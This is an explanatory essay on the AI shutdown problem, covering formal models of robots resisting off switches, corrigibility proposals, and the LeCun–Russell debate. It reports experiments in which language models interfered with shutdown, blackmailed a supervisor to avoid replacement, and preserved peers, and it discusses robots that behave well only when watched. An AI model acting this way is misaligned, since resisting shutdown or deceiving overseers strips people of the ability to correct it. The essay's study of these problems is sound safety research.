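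Thorstad mainly criticizes the argument that AI will disempower humanity. He points out that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that a machine would seek control over people. This is a serious gap in the argument for catastrophe, but it matters less to the owner of a coffee robot, who only wants to know whether the off switch will work.

He next objects to the counting itself. Suppose that, instead of switching off, the robot enters "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where it counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 places to stay, the junction has 1,003 possible endings, and shuffling different rewards among them would send the robot to Dreamland more than 99 per cent of the time. If this result is accepted, there is an easy way to make most agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between 1,000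 ways of counting sheep, but that reply rejects the count, which then can't be used to show that agents avoid a single off state.

That is a strong objection to inferring behaviour from the number of states, but it doesn't affect the coffee robot. The robot would get no coffee in any of Dreamland's 1,000 places, so it would avoid Dreamland just as it avoids its off switch.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about how real agents acquire their values by shuffling rewards. Suppose someone assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. The person was no more likely to become a criminal because these rearrangements exist, since upbringing doesn't assign values by shuffling them.

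In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar criticism of a later theorem about trained agents by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Krakovna and Kramar assume roughly that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the states it visited during training. In an unfamiliar situation, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep returning to turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that opposes it. With enough such states, the agent is very unlikely to choose shutdown. Thorstad replies that models generalise from their training, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. His evidence comes mostly from large models with very broad training. A household robot trained in a few kitchens might have less to generalise from, so the assumption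 could be more accurate there, though still extreme.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed, for the sake of argument, that a machine's goals are random. If no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy its desires, then for any two acts it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two acts to choose from, he found biases towards those that leave less to chance, those that keep its desires unchanged and those that allow more choices later. He found none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation as such. Gallow explains that a machine that dies has not changed its desires, even though it has not retained them.

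Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that the machine chooses the act with a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of acts available. With ten acts, a probability of 11 per cent would qualify. The bias towards later choices favours staying on at Turner's junction, where an active robot still has somewhere to go. That tendency may be slight for an agent about which we know nothing, but an owner who has ordered coffee knows much more about her robot's goal.

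In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responded to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and found at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. His proof applies to any ranking of final outcomes, whereas the earlier theorems assumed that the agent adds up rewards over time. He also proved that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, a coffee robot that can carry either a spare battery or a key to the lift gains more from the battery if it has far to go and more from the key if the coffee is upstairs. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The off switch is also a fairly clear case, since a machine that is off has almost no power.

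We may know which way a goal pushes the robot without knowing how strongly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the thesis that doesn't rely on random goals, but concedes to Gallow that knowing only the direction identifies an incentive without predicting what the agent will do. In the coffee model the strength is p − c − h, so we can't tell from the sign of p alone whether the robot will touch its switch.

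### Language models under notice of shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, measured how language models respond to a similar choice. They gave thirteen leading models mathematics problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and continued to answer problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

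This set-up meets all three of the coffee robot's conditions. The model received the message about the shutdown, could affect the shutdown from the computer it was working on, and still had problems to solve. Shutdown was also nearly certain, and at first the instructions did not require the model to allow it. Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising because the models had a task and no indication that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

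Schlatter and colleagues then added instructions, which worked somewhat like the penalty h. When they told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when they explained that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

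Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the same test. The company's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and attributed the model's resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be the main goal. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the team added an explanation of how to comply to the strengthened request. They also stopped when the team explained that a more capable system would replace the model.

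Three explanations are possible, and they predict different effects on the rate of resistance.

| Change to the test | Unfinished task | Unclear instructions | Wish to survive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown clearly outranks the task | falls | falls | may persist | 2% or less |
| Model learns that a better system will replace it | no change, or falls if the new system can finish | falls if the reason makes the request clearer | rises | none |

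The second row is the strongest evidence against a general wish to survive, because news of permanent replacement should have strengthened such a wish. Testing models that have no problems left to solve would also help, because only a wish to survive predicts that they would resist shutdown.

The other two explanations are harder to separate and may be parts of the same one. A model with an unfinished task and no clear ranking of its instructions has to decide which takes priority, and it may choose the task. Researchers on both sides agree that much of the behaviour comes from something like a drive to complete the task. This is the narrow form of the coffee argument, in which the robot resists shutdown because of its current errand. Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, since its resistance rate was 72 per cent even after a plain instruction to comply. A clearer test would instil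 a goal through training, leave it out of the prompt, and then give the model an unambiguous order to shut down.

Thorstad warns against inferring much about catastrophic risk from these results. They come from one kind of task in which resistance hurt nobody, and most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a general problem. Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that occurred despite an explicit instruction against it. These are good reasons not to extrapolate to a machine about to cause a disaster, but several capable models did interfere with a shutdown when only a list of sums was at stake.

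An experiment by Anthropic produced behaviour closer to Russell's more violent version. Claude 4 could learn from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Some models in Anthropic's tests resorted to blackmail when they faced only replacement, with no conflict over goals, and explicit warnings in the prompt did not stop it altogether. Those cases are hard to explain by an unfinished task or an unclear instruction. However, the researchers had written a scenario that left the model few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would choose to harm someone if it had Zador's wider range of options.

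According to Fortune (2026), a University of California study found that models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when the models had information that others existed. The researchers call this peer preservation. They suggest that the models may be imitating the human instinct to protect others, or that they have a general aversion to harming other agents. The coffee argument doesn't predict this behaviour, because keeping another model running doesn't help a model with its own task unless the two are working together.

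## Making a robot accept the off switch

The coffee robot resists shutdown because it gets no reward once it is off. An obvious fix is to reward it for stopping. Suppose the tea robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the tea and b if it stops before delivering it, and its owner will press the off button half the time unless the robot interferes. The robot can leave the button alone, prevent her from pressing it, or press it itself.

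| Payoff for stopping, b | Leave the button alone | Fight the owner off | Press the button itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.5 |

The robot does best by fighting when b is below 1, and by pressing its own button without making the tea when b is above 1. When b is exactly 1, the three choices tie, so the robot takes whichever requires the least effort. If the button is on its chest and the kettle is in the next room, the robot switches itself off.

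A machine-made summary of Miles's video covers two of these cases, one where a press is worth less to the robot than the tea and one where it is worth the same. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already proved in *Corrigibility* that a machine has a reason to prevent the press if it is worth too little, and to cause it if it is worth too much. They add that a rough balance may be enough when interference takes effort. If fighting or pressing takes effort worth 0.01 and making the tea takes none, the robot leaves the button alone for any b between 0.98 and 1.02. That range narrows as interference takes less effort.

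The designer could move the button to where only the owner can reach it, but the robot can still influence the owner. Suppose b is 0 and she presses the button nine times out of ten when she sees the robot heading for the baby. The short route is then worth about 0.1 and the long one 0.97, so the robot takes the long one. Once she leaves the room, the short route is worth 0.99 again, so a trial with her at the button doesn't show how the robot will behave when she is away. According to the summary, Miles called this "Volkswagen" behaviour, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

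If b is above 1, the robot wants her to press the button, and the quickest way to make her do it may be to threaten the baby. Soares and colleagues warn that such a machine might deliberately cause harm to get itself switched off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends giving an AI the final goal of shutting down, which it would pursue by doing useful work. If the AI escaped control and reached its own off button, it would press the button and do nothing worse. The paper argues that the danger of manipulation is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought. In a kitchen, the danger would depend largely on whether the robot could reach its button more easily than it could reach the baby.

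### Compensating the robot for a press

Even a perfectly chosen b soon goes out of date. A robot that isn't sure there is any milk may expect a value of 0.8 from its errand, and it will expect more once it opens the fridge and finds some. The reward for stopping would have to change with this expected value.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people stop it. In his scenario, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity, and an ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Soares and colleagues worked out a version for a shutdown button. Their machine has a normal objective, U_N, and a shutdown objective, U_S, which rewards it for turning off safely. If somebody presses the button after the machine has taken action a, it receives U_S plus a correction:

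f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction replaces the utility the machine expects from shutting down with the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the switch. Pressing and not pressing then have the same expected utility. Soares and colleagues prove that this machine will not give up any utility, however little, to make a press more or less likely, though it still shuts down after one.

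They wanted more than this from a machine they would call corrigible. It should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- repair safety measures such as the button when they break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new machines it builds.

They also required that the machine not cause the button to be pressed, and that it otherwise do its job. Utility indifference fails these requirements in two ways.

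The first is that the robot neglects the off switch. Suppose the tea robot writes the software for a motorised trolley, and adding a stop command would take time worth 0.001 cups of tea. If the trolley keeps rolling after someone presses the switch, the shutdown objective falls by 1,000. But the correction rises by 1,000 to offset this, so the robot leaves the command out and saves the 0.001 cups. Soares and colleagues use the example of heavy machinery on a building site.

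The second fault arises because the machine plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In their example, heads on a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine and tails is worth 0, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the machine first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The machine therefore treats heads as certain and values the plan at 10. A tea robot with this fault might arrange to switch itself off whenever it spilled the cup. If it couldn't reach the button, it might instead commit itself to smashing something after a spill, so that its owner would press the button.

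Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second fault. They found the first harder to fix, since a machine that behaves exactly as if its button will never matter has no reason to maintain it. Armstrong's own version avoids this neglect but still makes the machine act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. They also rejected adding separate penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, which they compared to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They concluded that the problem remained wide open.

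### The off-switch game

A robot that is indifferent to being switched off gains nothing from its owner's judgement. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues looked for a robot that would value that judgement. Their model, an assistance game, formalises Russell's remedy of making the robot unsure what its owner wants.

The robot has an action in mind, such as carrying the tea down the corridor. It can disable its switch and go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the owner decides whether to stop it. Suppose there is something on the corridor floor that is probably a toy but may be the baby. The robot thinks that going ahead is worth +10 to the owner with a chance of 0.7 and −10 with a chance of 0.3. If she can see which it is and always judges correctly, the choices are worth:

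go ahead: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

switch off: 0

wait for her: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot waits, because she will stop it exactly when going ahead would leave her 10 worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad for her. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

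Uncertainty about the objective leads the robot to accept the off switch only if it also treats a press as evidence about what she wants. If it thought her presses were random and expected her to allow 70 per cent of its actions, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and it would disable the switch.

### How good the owner's judgement must be

People press buttons by mistake and fail to press them in time. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

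0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This beats going ahead only while e is below 0.3, the robot's own estimate of the chance that its action is harmful. More generally, if that estimate is q, going ahead is worth 10 − 20q and waiting is worth 10 − 10q − 10e, so waiting is better only when e is less than q. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot therefore defers only to a person who errs less often than it expects its own action to be harmful.

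| Robot's estimate of harm, q | Go ahead | Wait, if the owner errs 10% of the time | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 6 | waits |
| 0.05 | 9 | 8.5 | goes ahead |
| 0.001 | 9.98 | 8.99 | goes ahead |

A designer sometimes wants what the last two rows show. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an automated car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. But the same arithmetic applies to a robot that is confident but wrong. If it has mistaken the baby for a toy and puts the chance of harm at 0.001, it will override an owner who is right nine times out of ten. TheTVDB's *Stop Button Solution?* (2020) dates Miles's follow-up video on this approach to 3 August 2017, and Summify's machine-generated summary of the video includes the same drawback.

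The designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

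Their model of human error is also optimistic. The owner errs often when little is at stake and seldom when a lot is. At one setting of the model, she is wrong 45 per cent of the time about an action worth plus or minus 1, but only 12 per cent of the time about one worth plus or minus 10. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both this pattern and the bell-shaped beliefs the original paper gave the robot typically unrealistic. An owner who panics when she sees the baby on the floor could easily be least reliable when the stakes are highest. The 2017 paper works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

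### Other reasons to bypass her

In the game, the robot can learn only from the owner's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, investigate and then decide. If it could inspect the corridor with a 5 per cent error rate, this plan would be worth 6.5, compared with 6 for waiting for an owner who errs 10 per cent of the time.

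The robot's model of its owner may also be wrong in a way that pressing the off switch cannot correct. Soares and colleagues had raised this objection a year before the off-switch game. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction, leave it to learn what satisfies them, and expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The machine is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and is willing to learn. But it is certain that satisfaction is the goal, so it resists when they try to stop it drugging people. Ryan Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines this kind of failure in assistance games, known technically as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The tea robot would have the same fault if its list of things the owner might care about included tea, speed and clean floors but not the baby. Its uncertainty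 about those three would give it no reason to treat her lunge for the button as a warning about the baby.

Even a perfectly rational owner and a robot with the right goal can disagree if they see different things. Suppose the owner hears crying from the corridor and would sensibly stop the robot. The robot can see that the sound comes from a television and the corridor is empty. Going ahead is worth 10, and waiting is worth 0 because she will press the switch, so the robot bypasses her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players with different information. In this example, the robot could tell her about the television, but she would have to decide whether to believe it, and a robot with worse intentions could tell her the same thing.

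### A robot with no preference about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a third line of defence in case designers fail to give a machine the right goals and also fail to make it dislike resisting shutdown. In the table at the start of this section, the robot was indifferent to the button only at b = 1, and a slightly better cup of tea would have ended that indifference. Thornley traces this fragility to the assumption that the machine can rank every pair of outcomes, and he proposes dropping that assumption.

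Thornley calls a possible life of the machine, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. He proposes that the machine should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. A tea robot that meets this condition prefers five cups by evening to four by evening, and two cups by noon to one by noon. But it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening, however many cups each contains. No single score could represent these preferences, because if two cups by noon tied with both four and five by evening, four and five would have to tie with each other. People have gaps like this in their preferences too. Thornley's example is someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't when the mint has chocolate chips, although he prefers mint with chips to mint without.

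"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. The machine prefers an option if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. From POST and some further conditions, Thornley proves a result he calls Neutrality, roughly that the machine never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run. A prompt from a later experiment shows the difference this makes. An AI is drafting a speech for a mayor, and it can spend some of its time making an early shutdown less likely.

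| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Delay shutdown | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An ordinary maximiser delays the shutdown to gain half a point. A neutral machine compares lives of equal length, 4 with 3 and 9 with 8. Doing nothing scores higher in both cases, so the machine doesn't try to change the odds of shutdown. It would do the same even if its goal were a bad one, such as making paperclips, because the argument doesn't depend on which of two equally long lives it prefers.

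One objection is that people can exploit gaps in a machine's preferences. A trader might lead it through a series of swaps until it has paid for something it could have had for free, which would give it a reason to fill in the gaps. Thornley replies that the machine can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but engineers only need to be able to build a machine that does it.

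In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained such a machine by reducing its reward each time it chose a run length it had already chosen. The machine can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by picking lengths at random and then working as well as it can within the length it picked. The method worked in simple gridworlds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues extended it to neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The gridworld agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. In new gridworlds, these agents varied the length of their runs, which agents trained with an ordinary reward never did. Compared with those agents, they also collected 11 to 18 per cent more of the coins available in the time they had chosen.

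The language models faced 500 prompts like the mayor's speech, a kind of choice they had not trained on.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of delaying shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Qwen: prompts where delay was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% |
| Llama: average probability of delaying shutdown | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Llama: prompts where delay was the likeliest choice | 53% | 0% |

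The effect is large, but a fully neutral model would have had a probability of zero. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying would have improved its work at every length. The models chose between described options, and none had a real switch to disable. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, offers a more realistic test. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work, and the agent can then check that the request is genuine and either stop or carry on.

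Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent give up too much. In one of his gridworlds, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, giving it time to collect more coins. A neutral agent chooses the short run half the time, and would do so even if the long run offered a thousand times as many coins. A neutral household robot might not recharge if a flat battery counted as shutdown and charging took time from its errands. Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure of usefulness ignores such losses. They intend to use the method where machines can't predict with certainty how long they will run. Thornley argues that neutral machines can still be useful there, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

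Thorstad also questions whether a machine needs this treatment to obey a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a theorem about what a machine prefers before a request may not describe what it prefers afterwards, especially if it takes the request as a sign of danger. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which works only if the machine cares what people want and interprets them correctly. Thornley's proposal is meant for machines that don't meet those conditions.

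### The emergency stop on real machines

Engineers have a much older answer, which is to make the stop button work independently of the software. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, the stop must work at all times and override every other function. Once somebody has pressed the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets the button by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. On many robots, pressing the button opens a circuit and cuts power to the motors without going through the program that plans the robot's tasks.

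This is enough for a robot that can't plan around its button. Soares and colleagues say that making simple machines stop at the press of a button is straightforward. Even for the tea robot, the hardware removes the option of receiving the signal, comparing 1 with b and carrying on.

The robot still has the same reason to stop the owner from pressing the button, and it can still do so by holding her arm, keeping its back to the wall so that she can't reach the button, or behaving well until she goes out. A second button on a remote control would make some of this harder, but she would have no reason to press either one while the robot gave her no cause for alarm. She also has to be quick, because a robot moving at one metre per second travels a metre and a half if she takes a second and a half to notice the baby and hit the button.

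Cutting the power can also do harm, for instance if the robot is carrying a full kettle down the stairs. ISO 13850 therefore allows two kinds of stop, one that cuts power immediately and one that first brings the machine to a controlled halt. Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty defining shutdown for a machine in charge of a building site, where halting every crane immediately might endanger people nearby. A designer can choose between the two stops in advance for a robot with one body and known motors. The choice is harder for an AI that has started other programs on other computers, because no single circuit would stop them all.

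## Whether anyone would build such a robot

Penalties, learned uncertainty and stop buttons are remedies for a robot whose designer gave it only one goal. A common objection is that no competent designer would do that. If so, the tea, coffee and vase stories are warnings about a machine that nobody will build, and they may mislead people about real ones.

Yann LeCun raised this objection in a 2019 Facebook thread archived as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He had posted an opinion piece he wrote with Zador, and a reader, Elliot Olds, replied that a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown. Russell followed with his coffee model, and Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to answer it. LeCun made technical objections to the model and also argued that people would take precautions.

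### Brakes, laws and police robots

LeCun wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which he agreed was true, but he asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Designers would also keep a way to add new terms when the machine did something unforeseen, as education and laws do for people. If that failed, he argued, the machine would still be physically vulnerable, since even a virus can kill a far more intelligent being. People could also build a second machine solely to neutralise the first, and he expected the second to win every time if the two had similar computing resources.

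Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, made a milder version of the point. She thought it would be odd to build a robot that can fetch coffee and kill people without also giving it priorities, so it understands that coffee isn't worth a life. She accepted that aligning machines with human values was still a research challenge, but expected future machines to use the results of that research. Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, replied that an objective would need too many caveats to list them all, and that businesses have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

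Each precaution against the tea robot has limits. A safeguard term for the baby in the robot's objective would protect only the baby. If the robot is physically weak, humanity may be safe from it, since a family could overpower it with a broom, but it could run over the baby first. A guard robot rewarded only for stopping the tea robot would also have an objective that left out everything else, and might knock over the vase in the struggle. Bengio raised this concern about LeCun's defensive machines, which could also be misaligned and would be armed. LeCun replied that they would be like police with jurisdiction only over other AI systems.

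Updating the objective is the most promising of these precautions, but the robot can resist it just as it can resist the off switch. Suppose the tea robot's owner is about to add a term for the vase, which will make the robot take the long route from then on. By its current objective, the robot would lose the short route's advantage of 0.02 cups a trip, or 20 cups over a thousand trips, so it has a reason to avoid the update.

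LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify their firmware. He also pointed out that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". Nothing would lead such a system to resist an update. This argument doesn't apply to a robot that makes new plans to achieve its objective while it works, as the robots in all three stories do.

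### What the coffee model leaves open

Much of the disagreement arose because the participants were defending different claims. Russell argued that a robot with a bare objective will behave badly, while LeCun mostly denied that anyone would give a powerful robot such an objective.

The coffee model supports only Russell's claim. It contains no engineers, customers or regulators, so it can't be used to predict which objectives people will choose. The argument that designers would fit brakes doesn't refute the mathematics, because anyone who makes it has accepted that the car is dangerous without brakes.

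We can't predict what people will build by counting possible objectives. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a comparison with aeroplanes in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If there are ten windows, each either open or shut, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations have at least one open. Aeroplanes still fly with their windows shut, because engineers don't pick combinations at random. To predict what a household robot will be like, we need to know how people develop robots and what makes them reject a design.

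### Clicks, photographs and smoke

Russell did have evidence about what people build. When Rossi asked why anyone would make machines that weren't aligned with our values, he answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." The standard model of AI, he said, assumes a fixed and known objective. One of his examples was social media software that selected content to maximise clicks. Another was photo-labelling software that minimised its total number of errors. In 2015 Google's software labelled photographs of Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and his friend as gorillas, a mistake that such an objective treats as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog.

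LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He thought this unremarkable, since people correct bad side effects as they emerge. Russell said this proved his point. Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong, he said, and had given that objective to a system that wasn't very clever but was extremely powerful, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day.

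The episode is good evidence that competent people deploy bare objectives and that they can replace them. It is weaker evidence about robots in the home, because an owner can see a broken vase, whereas the harm from a badly chosen feed is spread across many people and hard to trace.

Russell connected his argument to what economists call externalities, the costs an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision. He described them as things that an objective leaves out and that are damaged when a system optimises it. When a factory pollutes the air, a government can measure the pollution and tax it, which works like the penalty for the broken vase. But nobody knows how to put a price on manipulating what people want or believe. Russell therefore preferred "minimally invasive" systems, which leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

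LeCun maintained that existential threats have to be explicitly designed. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody invented the corporation to endanger humanity, but in his account fossil-fuel companies, pursuing the fixed objective of profit, foresaw global warming five decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone else. LeCun considered this a problem of law and economics that had nothing to do with AI as such. The comparison is imperfect because people run these companies and could understand the damage. But since those people had plenty of warning, the example also counts against the view that good sense will keep bare objectives out of powerful systems.

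By the end, LeCun thought that he and Russell perhaps agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

Bengio summarised the disagreement as being about whether people could handle misaligned values. He thought it reasonable to expect that they would, but not certain, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success while Russell was not. He also worried that a single foolish or greedy person might release a dangerous system. These concerns combine, because if 500 makers each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting their robot right, there would still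 be a 39 per cent chance that at least one got it wrong. Bengio added that more powerful systems can exploit a faulty objective more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to correct it.

### The robot that tears up the couch

Garfinkel's main argument is about how developers get a robot to work at all. Suppose they want one that cleans a house as well as a person does, and they reward it in simulation for leaving as little dust as possible. It may throw away dusty valuables or rip open couch cushions to reach the dust inside. The developers can add a penalty for throwing out the wrong objects, but they will struggle to write a line of code that separates rubbish from everything else.

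To get further, developers need better ways of giving the robot its goal. AI alignment researchers are working on methods by which it might learn from people who rate its behaviour, or infer what matters by watching somebody clean. Garfinkel argues that until these methods succeed, developers won't have a robot that even appears to be cleaning a house, and nobody will sell one that wrecks houses to minimise dust. Developers would notice the torn couches long before the robot became superintelligent.

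Garfinkel concludes that goals and capabilities develop together. A thermostat contains a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current at a set temperature. The strip gives the thermostat both its apparent goal of keeping the room's temperature steady and its ability to do so. Garfinkel contrasts this with a picture he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people first have a superintelligent system and then must work out how to make it put a strawberry on a plate without destroying the world. The tea errand similarly starts with a robot that is already a perfect planner and then adds a reward for tea.

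A robot that broke a vase on every trip would never leave the laboratory, which is a serious objection to reading the stories as forecasts. Lempel asked whether the argument depended on the robot having a narrow job, and Garfinkel thought it didn't. Developers could add shopping, email and a calendar, but they would still have to shape the robot's goals as they extended its abilities.

### The family cat

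Russell's story of a robot that cooks the family cat supports much the same conclusion. In his TED talk, the robot does this because the fridge is empty, and the headline reads "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner." Russell said that one such incident would end the domestic robot industry, so the industry has a huge incentive to get human values right long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. He had already made the commercial argument in Scientific American. In 2018, according to Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, he wanted a robot humble enough to call the mother and ask whether the cat was an acceptable ingredient.

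Russell expects the market to protect the cat, though he thinks it failed social media users. The cases differ because the family that loses its cat also bought the robot and knows what happened. Social media users don't pay for their feeds, and may never connect a change in their opinions with the feed's objective. A robot could also please its buyer while harming other people. Russell's coffee robot was ready to taser customers in Starbucks who had not bought it, and its owner might notice only that the coffee came quickly.

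Even a manufacturer with a strong incentive to avoid that headline may fail to find the fault if the robot cooks the cat only when the fridge is empty, the children are hungry and no adult is at home.

### Faults that tests miss

Suppose a manufacturer tests its robot on 10,000 errands and then sells a fleet that runs a million errands a day. If a fault has probability p on each errand, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in testing is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000.

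| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in testing | Average number of cases a day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 errands | nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 errands | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 errands | 1% | 1 |

Garfinkel's torn couches belong in the top row, and he is right that a robot that tears couches would never go on sale. The bottom row covers cases like the baby who crawls out from behind a door. The manufacturer would need about three million test errands to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that fault. One robot doing a hundred errands a day would take 82 years. A thousand robots could finish in a month, but the estimate holds only if the test houses have doors, babies and hurried errands in the same proportions as real homes.

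More trials won't expose a robot that behaves well only while somebody can reach its stop button, like the cleverer one Miles described on Clearer Thinking. The manufacturer would have to test it when it had no sign that anyone was watching, or examine how it chooses its actions.

Garfinkel accepts much of this. He describes an "unhappy valley" in which the methods for giving a system its goals are good enough to make it look right but not to make it right. His example, borrowed from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an AI that plans cities. A bad city plan may look sensible for years, whereas a torn couch is obvious at once. He also allows that a robot's goals may match its owner's where it trained and differ elsewhere, and that somebody might deliberately finish building a system that any sane developer would have abandoned. He adds that even a robot with the right goals could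 have accidents, just as human cleaners sometimes set houses on fire.

His argument therefore works best against the crudest version of each story. It suggests that shops are unlikely ever to sell a robot whose only goal is to make tea. It doesn't rule out a robot that treats the vase, the cat and the baby properly on nearly every trip but has learned a slightly wrong rule for the rest.

### Miles gives up the tea

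Robert Miles, who made the tea robot famous, had doubts about it by 2021. Partway through explaining it on the podcast, he said, "Let's ditch the tea example because I don't like it," and switched to the company's bank account. A little later he explained that he finds it hard to give specific examples because any of them will seem silly. He said it is silly to imagine someone creating a general AI and asking it for a cup of tea, and he made the same complaint about the bank account.

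The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested the example of a hedge fund that gives an AI access to its trading systems and has it make as much money as possible. Miles agreed that this was more realistic. It is also closer to Russell's evidence than the tea example is, because companies do use software to increase a target metric.

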